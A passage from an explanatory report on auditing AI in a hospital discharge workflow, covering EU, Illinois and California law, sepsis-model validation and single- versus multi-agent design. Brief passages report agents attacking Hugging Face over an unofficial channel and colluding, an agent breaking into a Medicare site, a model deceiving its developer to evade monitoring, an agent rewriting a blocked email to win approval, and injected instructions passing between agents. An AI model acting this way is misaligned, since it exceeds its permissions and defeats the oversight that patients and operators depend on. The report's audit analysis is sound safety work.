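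Security is another reason, because each additional organisation that stores full traces is another place they can be stolen from. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later, in a second incident, had probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but evaluators hold material that thieves and rival companies would want. During the review of OpenAI's monitoring system, the outside researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Such rules reduce the risk of a leak but make it harder for evaluators to work without the company watching.

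These arguments support having a few strong auditors, but they don't require the developer to be one of them or to choose the questions. A central team that serves 20 hospitals can also spread its fixed costs, can secure one store of logs instead of 20, and has no reason to protect the company that sold the agents. It would have more bargaining power than a single hospital when asking that company for its part of the trace. But if the team used one AI auditor for all 20 hospitals, any fault that auditor can't detect would go unnoticed at all of them.

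## What laws require to be logged and audited

A hospital with little bargaining power may be able to rely on the law to get its suppliers' records. The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for certain systems. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and California has passed two laws about AI auditors. Six American companies also signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. None of these texts has specific rules for groups of agents, so applying them to version B requires some interpretation.

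### Logs and oversight under the EU's AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. AI in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, is also generally high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems with an amending law known as the Omnibus. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

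Software that estimates a patient's medical risk to decide who gets follow-up care would probably count as a medical device, so the later date is more likely to apply to version B. The Act may not cover the LACE index in version A, because the Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, while LACE adds up points by fixed rules. A readmission model built with machine learning would fall under the Act's definition.

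The Act divides the duties between the deployer, which uses a system, and the provider, which develops it or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

| Article | Who bears the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand, monitor, override and stop the system |
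| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assigning competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitoring how it works, and keeping the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 describes the purpose of the logs more than their contents. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the system after sale, and letting the deployer follow its operation. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A supplier could therefore argue that a list of model calls, tool calls and errors is enough.

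*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that an ordinary event log isn't enough when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and the log doesn't show these. On this reading, version B's log would have to show which agent passed a task to which, and whether the nurse really reviewed the letter. This interpretation is reasonable, but no court can rule on it until the duties take effect.

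### One system or four

The Act doesn't define an agent, and how much of version B it covers depends on whether the four agents are one system. If each were a separate system, only the risk agent would clearly have a medical purpose. The booking and writing agents might count as office software with no logging requirement, although they produced the letter with the wrong date. It makes more sense to treat version B as one system, because the Act's requirements depend on a system's intended purpose and the agents share the purpose of arranging care after discharge. But a company that sells only the booking agent would have reason to describe it as a separate product.

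If the hospital buys version B as a finished product, the seller is the provider. If the hospital combines the agents itself and puts the result into service under its own name, it would probably be both provider and deployer. Before use, it would then have to show that the whole system meets the Act's requirements. That would be hard for a hospital that doesn't test even its predictive models.

When the agents come from several suppliers, the logs are likely to stay with several companies, because Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs under a party's own control. Neither article obliges the companies to combine them. Article 25 helps somewhat by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A hospital that is the provider could use this to insist that every supplier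 pass on the run identifiers, but one that is only a deployer would have to ask the seller.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs. It is long enough to investigate why a patient was readmitted within 30 days, but an injured patient may not bring a claim for years. Other laws may require the hospital to keep some records longer, while data-protection law may require it to delete others.

### What effective oversight would take

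Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system should know its limits, notice when something is wrong, and resist the tendency to trust its output automatically. They must also be able to override or stop it. A nurse with only a stop button would have been very unlikely to catch the letter with the wrong date, which went out within half a minute. For oversight to be effective, she would need to approve the letter before it goes out, with the current booking and the pharmacy's list shown next to the draft.

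She would also need enough time. Spending one minute on each of 200 letters a day would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. In a minute she could compare two dates but probably not notice that a summary had left out warfarin. At ten minutes per letter, the hospital would need more than four nurses who did nothing else. The Act requires oversight staff to have competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time per decision, so a hospital could appoint a well-trained nurse and still give her far more letters than she could check properly.

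The Act leaves a similar gap for logs, because it doesn't specify how many runs anyone has to read or how well an AI auditor must perform. A provider could meet Article 12 with logs that nobody reads until a patient complains. Article 26 does require the hospital to monitor the system, so a hospital that never looked at any evidence of how its agents behaved would break the law. The provider also has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale.

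### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois requires independent audits of some AI model developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audit requirement covers developers of these models whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in Illinois, which in effect means every major developer in the world. California and New York have similar laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither requires independent audits.

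From 2028, each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from its internal use of its own models. Each year, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the developer's own framework, and assesses its internal controls. Because the developer writes the framework, it has considerable influence over the standard. Even so, an auditor could ask whether the right managers had the authority to act on a warning. Wijk and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's safeguards in this way after the attack on Hugging Face because their agreement did not cover that question.

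The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying or even note-taking. The law does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or run the models.

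Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general also receives the redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since $1 million would pay for only two days of OpenAI's search through its old records, reputational damage is probably the stronger deterrent.

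These audits would not help a patient who received a harmful letter. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The definition excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model materially contributed to it. The law does not require the auditor to examine how a hospital has connected its agents. In *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, MS Law Group similarly reads the law as covering how developers build the most powerful systems rather than how businesses use them.

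The duty to report incidents is narrow too. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. The OpenAI agent's break-in at the Medicare statistics site would probably not have qualified, since it caused no known injury and nothing close to catastrophic damage. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified, because critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

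### California's auditors and the White House Accord

California's laws regulate who may call themselves an auditor but do not require anyone to be audited. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating experts as independent verification organisations. The criteria cover AI systems in operation as well as models, so such an organisation could assess version B. The hospital would have an incentive to hire one, because an audit that follows the agency's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from the system.

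From 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) allows only registered auditors to offer or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not audit a system they helped to build, and they must keep the documents behind their findings for ten years. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, so an auditor who had only about 30% of the agents' activity, as at one point in the Hugging Face investigation, would have to disclose this. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead, though those rules were not designed for reading agent traces.

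The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outsider assess it, and send the reports to an independent board committee. The monitoring must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as they did at Hugging Face. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

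| | Who is covered | What the auditor examines | Who pays | What the auditor may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework, and internal controls | The developer | What is reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek state designation | Risks of an AI system or model | The assessed party may pay | Whatever the contract allows |
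| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Controls needed for that compliance | Usually the client | Whatever the contract allows, but the report must disclose gaps |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | Not specified | Not specified |

Signing the accord would not exempt a company from Illinois's audit requirement. SB 315 lets a developer follow a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires audits at least as strict, and the accord doesn't require anything. The accord does leave open whether its commitments could be turned into law.

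### Guidance written for agents

Governments have begun to publish advice specifically about agents. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI recommends testing agents together as well as individually. Joint testing would help the hospital, because a record agent that writes good summaries and a risk agent that reads them well can still fail if each leaves the other to check the pharmacy's list.

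The Australian government commissioned a more detailed framework. In it, Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by what rules, if any, bind all the agents. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to find out which situation it is in before deploying agents, and to recognise which risks it can't control alone.

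Suppose version B's booking agent starts negotiating appointments with an outside clinic's agent. The hospital can log its own agent's messages but cannot inspect the clinic agent's instructions or order the clinic to keep that agent's trace. The two organisations would have to agree in advance on shared identifiers and on access to logs after a failure. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk and where nobody currently can, but their report deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

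### The cost of rules and the people they leave out

Technology companies object that different rules in every state would hurt small firms most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. He wants a single national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

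The objection is weak against SB 315's audits, because a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need one. It is stronger against rules on auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) puts the cost of running an earlier version of the state's auditor scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover all of that, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily pay this, but a small nonprofit might have to stop offering audits to the charities that can least afford them elsewhere.

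Exempting small firms and ordinary uses lowers costs but leaves people with less protection. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, so a patient harmed by version B in Illinois can't sue under it and would have to rely on other laws, such as those on negligence. Some broader protections have also weakened. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notices, a change that Butler's organisation says removed many important safety and testing requirements.

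Congress may also limit what states can do. As introduced, the federal FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party auditing. In November 2026 one of its sponsors proposed to let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would therefore not require an audit of version B either.

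The bill would leave states free to regulate organisations that use AI, so a state could still require hospitals to audit their agents. Requiring close review of every run would probably keep small clinics from using such systems. It would cost less to require checks only on actions that can't be undone, such as sending a letter about medicines, and those are the actions most likely to hurt a patient.

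## Whether simpler systems are easier to oversee

The hospital could keep version A, in which software only gives a nurse a score, instead of paying to check everything that version B does. Nemkova and colleagues expect such tools to be easier to audit. Hospitals have used them for years, so there is evidence on how well people oversee them.

### An advisory tool that did worse than claimed

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a risk. It gave one score, and a clinician decided what to do.

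Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and called this substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported. According to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

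The two sides disagreed mainly about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. An auditor of version A must make a similar choice, such as whether to count a planned return to hospital as a readmission.

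Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The second version did better than the first at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

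Even the better version needs checking at each hospital. To catch 60% of cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another site at 37. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using their scores. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

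The verdict also depends on whether the auditor counts patients or scores. The software recalculates each score every 15 minutes, and half of the Michigan patients received 93 scores or more. It flagged four to eight patients for each one with sepsis, but when every score was counted separately, it raised 24 to 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises the many studies that count only by patient. Counting by score is a better measure of a nurse's workload, since she has to deal with every alert.

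So a simple tool can spread to hundreds of hospitals before outsiders show how often it is wrong. But once researchers had the scores and the outcomes, they could use a standard statistic to measure its errors over tens of thousands of patients. Researchers testing version B in a similar way would also have to judge its summaries, bookings and letters, and no single number covers all of these.

### What a log of scores leaves out

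Suppose the hospital keeps every score from version A and every readmission. This log still doesn't show how the scores affected anyone's decisions.

The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The log would then show a high score next to a prescription, which looks like a successful warning. To check for this, Wong, Currey and colleagues also tested whether the second version gave a warning before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. On this test, the second version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

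A warning that leads staff to prevent the predicted outcome counts as a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a tool appears less accurate because it succeeds.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction for this. The true share of correct alerts is

P(D | A) − CE / P(A),

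where P(D | A) is the share of flagged patients who have the bad outcome, P(A) is the share of all patients whom the tool flags, and CE is the change that the tool causes in the overall rate of bad outcomes.

Suppose version A flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without follow-up calls, 60 of the 200 would be readmitted, but the calls prevent 30 of those readmissions. The log therefore records 30 readmissions among the 200 flagged patients, so 15% of the alerts seem correct. The tool lowered the overall readmission rate by 3 percentage points, so CE is −3%, and the corrected share is 15% + 3%/20% = 30%.

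The log does not contain CE, so to estimate it the hospital needs to know which patients received calls before and after it introduced the tool, and how much a call helps. In simulations, the uncorrected share of correct alerts was about 65% too low when the tool made treatment 16 percentage points more likely, while the corrected figure stayed close to the truth. But the method assumes that the hospital has measured everything that affects both who gets a call and who comes back, and the hospital can't prove that from any data. The method also covers only tools that give each patient one prediction, so it wouldn't work for sepsis scores that change every 15 minutes. The hospital could avoid these assumptions by hiding the score for some randomly chosen patients, but those patients might miss help they needed.

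A harmful tool can look accurate for a similar reason. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can still rank patients accurately after a hospital introduces it, even while its use harms them. Suppose the hospital assumed that follow-up was pointless for patients with high scores and gave their clinic places to others. The high-scoring patients would come back, and the predictions would look correct in the log.

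Recording what staff did with each alert helps, but it doesn't establish the effect of the alert. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of another sepsis tool, TREWS, in 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not assign fast and slow responses at random, so patients who got a fast response may have differed in other ways.

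A log also can't distinguish agreement from undue reliance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%. In each case, a log would show a qualified person making the final decision. The hospital could learn more by having nurses write down their own view of some patients before seeing the score, and comparing it with their final decision.

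### One agent or several at the same budget

If the hospital needs software that acts, it could still use one agent instead of five. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested how using a single agent affects accuracy. They used questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that required combining several facts. They limited the number of reasoning tokens each system could use and, in multi-agent systems, divided this budget among the agents.

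The table shows the average share of correct answers for four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro). In the chain, a planner divides the question into steps, and each agent passes its result to the next. In the team with roles, two agents solve the question, one collects facts and one looks for pitfalls. In the debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other.

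| Reasoning budget, tokens | Single agent | Chain | Team with roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The multi-agent systems did better than the single agent only at the smallest token budget, which is too small for any useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, the team and the debate had nearly caught up with the single agent. The single agent also tended to use fewer tokens than its budget allowed.

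Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that other agents write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the original text does. An agent with the full text could always write the same messages itself and then decide as their receiver would. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher than the receiver's.

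The theorem limits what an ideal reader could do, but real models overlook things in long or confusing texts, and a good summary can make the relevant fact easier to use. The theorem also doesn't apply if an agent adds new information, for example by opening the pharmacy's list.

Tran and Kiela tested the first exception by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B. The chain did better than the single agent when they replaced 70% of the text's tokens with random ones, but the single agent stayed ahead when they only added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. Text with random tokens might resemble a badly scanned patient record, but only crudely.

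Some strong models may also gain from debate. On MuSiQue with a budget of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 47.0% of the questions correctly in a debate and 41.9% alone. But a single agent told to list and weigh different readings of the question reached 45.5%, so most of the gain didn't require a second agent.

None of these tasks involved tools. Kim and colleagues tested agents with tools at equal budgets. They found the large advantage described earlier for centralised groups on financial analysis, but also large losses on Minecraft planning. Tran and Kiela also cite MedAgentBoard, a set of medical tasks on which groups of agents did better only in some cases. One agent is therefore the sensible default for the hospital, unless a test on its own discharges shows that several do better on the same budget.

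Fewer agents should make some audits easier. One agent has one history, so the auditor doesn't have to link separate logs or look for facts lost between them. But Chen and colleagues' AI auditor had about as much trouble finding the faulty step with the single agent in TraceElephant as with the groups of agents.

### The argument for dividing the work

Eric Drexler argues in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) that several agents are easier to oversee than one, and that important tasks should not be entrusted to a single opaque agent. In an open agency, some AI models propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose among the proposals. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan as limited tasks, with budgets and checks.

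In version B, this would mean that the record agent can read the patient's file but can't contact anyone, the booking agent can change only the calendar, and the writing agent can only draft. If an operation disappeared from the calendar, the auditor would know that only the booking agent could have removed it. If a scanned letter contained hidden instructions to email the file to a stranger, the agent that read it couldn't send the email. A single agent with all of these permissions could do the damage in one step, and the auditor would have to consider every part of its history as a possible cause.

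Dividing work among agents also produces text that people can check. Tran and Kiela point out that the chain turns intermediate steps into explicit messages, while a single agent keeps them within one line of reasoning. The hospital's auditor could compare the record agent's summary with the file and see that warfarin is missing. A single agent might never write a summary, and its provider might not show its reasoning.

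The amount of visible reasoning can differ too. With a budget of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced an average of 217 to 286 tokens of reasoning as a single agent and 483 to 565 as a chain, depending on which of the two systems answered correctly. For Qwen3-30B the difference was small. More text can show an auditor where a system went wrong, though it isn't always a better explanation. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single Gemini agent answered correctly, the chain had found the right answer in its reasoning but did not give it as its final answer.

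Drexler's argument depends on several conditions:

- Software outside the models has to enforce the permissions. An instruction not to send email is only a request, and a model may ignore it.
- The logged messages have to contain what the agents really pass to one another. This fails if they exchange internal states, as in LatentMAS, or find an unofficial channel, as the agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.
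- The agents that criticise must be able to catch the others' mistakes and be willing to report them. Copies of one model may share a blind spot, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face helped one another at the expense of their own tasks.
- Someone has to compare the final result with the original task.

Permissions also don't stop one agent from passing harmful instructions to another. The record agent can't email the file, but it could copy the hidden instructions into its summary, and the writing agent might follow them.

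A hospital can get some of these benefits without several agents, because a checkable boundary between steps helps the auditor whether or not a different agent works on each side of it. An ordinary program could make one model write a summary, check it against the pharmacy's list, and only then let the model continue. It could also give the model different permissions at each step. Asking for written steps may reduce accuracy, though. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the instructions to list and weigh readings lowered Qwen3-30B's score on MuSiQue from 27.1% to 23.9%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 33.4% to 36.9%.

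### Design choices for the hospital

The hospital can make version B easier to audit in several ways, each with its own cost.

| Choice | What it makes visible | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | Any step that is missing or out of order | Delay, and trouble with unusual patients |
| Central orchestrator | All assignments in one transcript | Extra tokens, and one agent whose mistakes can reach all the others |
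| Structured messages | Empty fields and dates that don't match | Work on the forms, and the loss of facts that have no field |
| Human approval before irreversible actions | Who authorised which version of a letter | Staff time and delay |
| Fewer agents | The whole task in fewer histories | Wider permissions for each agent, and fewer intermediate results to check |

Running the steps in a fixed order would have prevented the letter with the wrong date. With a fixed order, the hospital may not need a language model as orchestrator. A short program could start each step, and the auditor could read its rules instead of guessing why a model delegated a task. Some cases won't fit this order, such as a patient who moves to another city before the appointment. The program should pass these cases to a nurse rather than let an agent work out what to do.

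Structured messages work well for dates, medicines and test results, but the form might have no field for recording that a patient can't travel on Fridays. A box for other remarks would preserve this, although a program couldn't check it. The hospital could have the nurse closely read only the letters for patients with a remark in this box, which would take less time than reading every letter closely.

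Human approval is most useful before an irreversible action, and the log should record more than the approval itself. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a rule, rewrites the email and gets approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the approved email can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. The log should therefore record the blocked attempt, the wait for a person's decision and the approval as separate entries.

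The person who approves can also influence the agent. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, gave language models the role of an accountant checking a company's figures. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, while the audit team expected about $1.9 million to $2 million. After the model made its own estimate, someone told it the figure was too high or too low but gave no new evidence.

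Across twelve model settings, the models changed their estimates under pressure from a superior, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm. In most settings, they did not give in to pressure from the client's finance chief. The models had no tools, and because the cases had no correct answer, the experiment does not show whether the changes made the estimates worse.

If the same thing happened in version B, a nurse might say that a risk looks too high, and the risk agent might lower its estimate. The log would then show the nurse and the agent agreeing, although the agent had only repeated her opinion. Wang recommends allowing a revision only when there is new evidence. The nurse could still overrule the agent, but its original estimate would stay in the record unless she added a fact, such as that the patient now lives with a daughter who can help.

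Reducing the number of agents works best where ordinary software can do their work. The hospital could calculate the risk with the LACE index and book the visit with its existing scheduling program. It would need a language model only to summarise the record and draft the letter, which a nurse would approve with the file in front of her. The auditor could recalculate the score, check the booking log, and compare just the summary and the letter with the patient's file. This version would adapt less well to unusual patients than version B, and the hospital would still need to test the LACE scores against its own readmissions. For routine discharges, it seems better unless version B prevents clearly more readmissions.

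### Justifying the choice

Nemkova and colleagues ask developers to justify a system's complexity, though they don't argue that complex systems are always irresponsible. They want developers to explain why a task needs a certain level of autonomy or coordination, who can operate and maintain the system, how anyone will detect its failures, and how the people it affects can contest its output. This explanation would be part of a minimal reporting standard that also requires papers to name the community the work is meant to help, support claims of social benefit with suitable evidence, describe the role of the people concerned, and report limitations and failures.

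A good answer for version B would compare it with a simpler system. A supplier could run one agent and five agents on the same past discharges with the same budget, and report how many bookings and letters each setup got wrong. Without such a test, a developer can justify almost any design by saying that the task is complex. The hospital should also ask how a patient can get a wrong letter corrected, since the logs would not help a patient who doesn't know they exist.

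Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card that covers the evidence a system leaves behind. Its first five questions follow their five dimensions of auditability, and the sixth is about what happens when logs are missing or separated from the output. In version A, the hospital could recalculate a lost score from the patient's record but couldn't recover the nurse's reasons. In version B, it might have to ask several suppliers for their parts of the trace, and a new run could produce a different letter.

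Nian and colleagues fill in part of a card for their own program, Aegis, and acknowledge that it has no built-in way to recover missing logs. They also suggest that the software used to build agents should fill in part of the card automatically, which would help small hospitals that can't investigate a product themselves.

A card is a self-description and can be wrong, so a hospital would need to test a few answers, for instance by asking the supplier to reconstruct a past run. The card also doesn't cover how well the system does its job. The first Epic model could have done well on most of the questions if its scores had been kept in a complete, signed log, even though it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.
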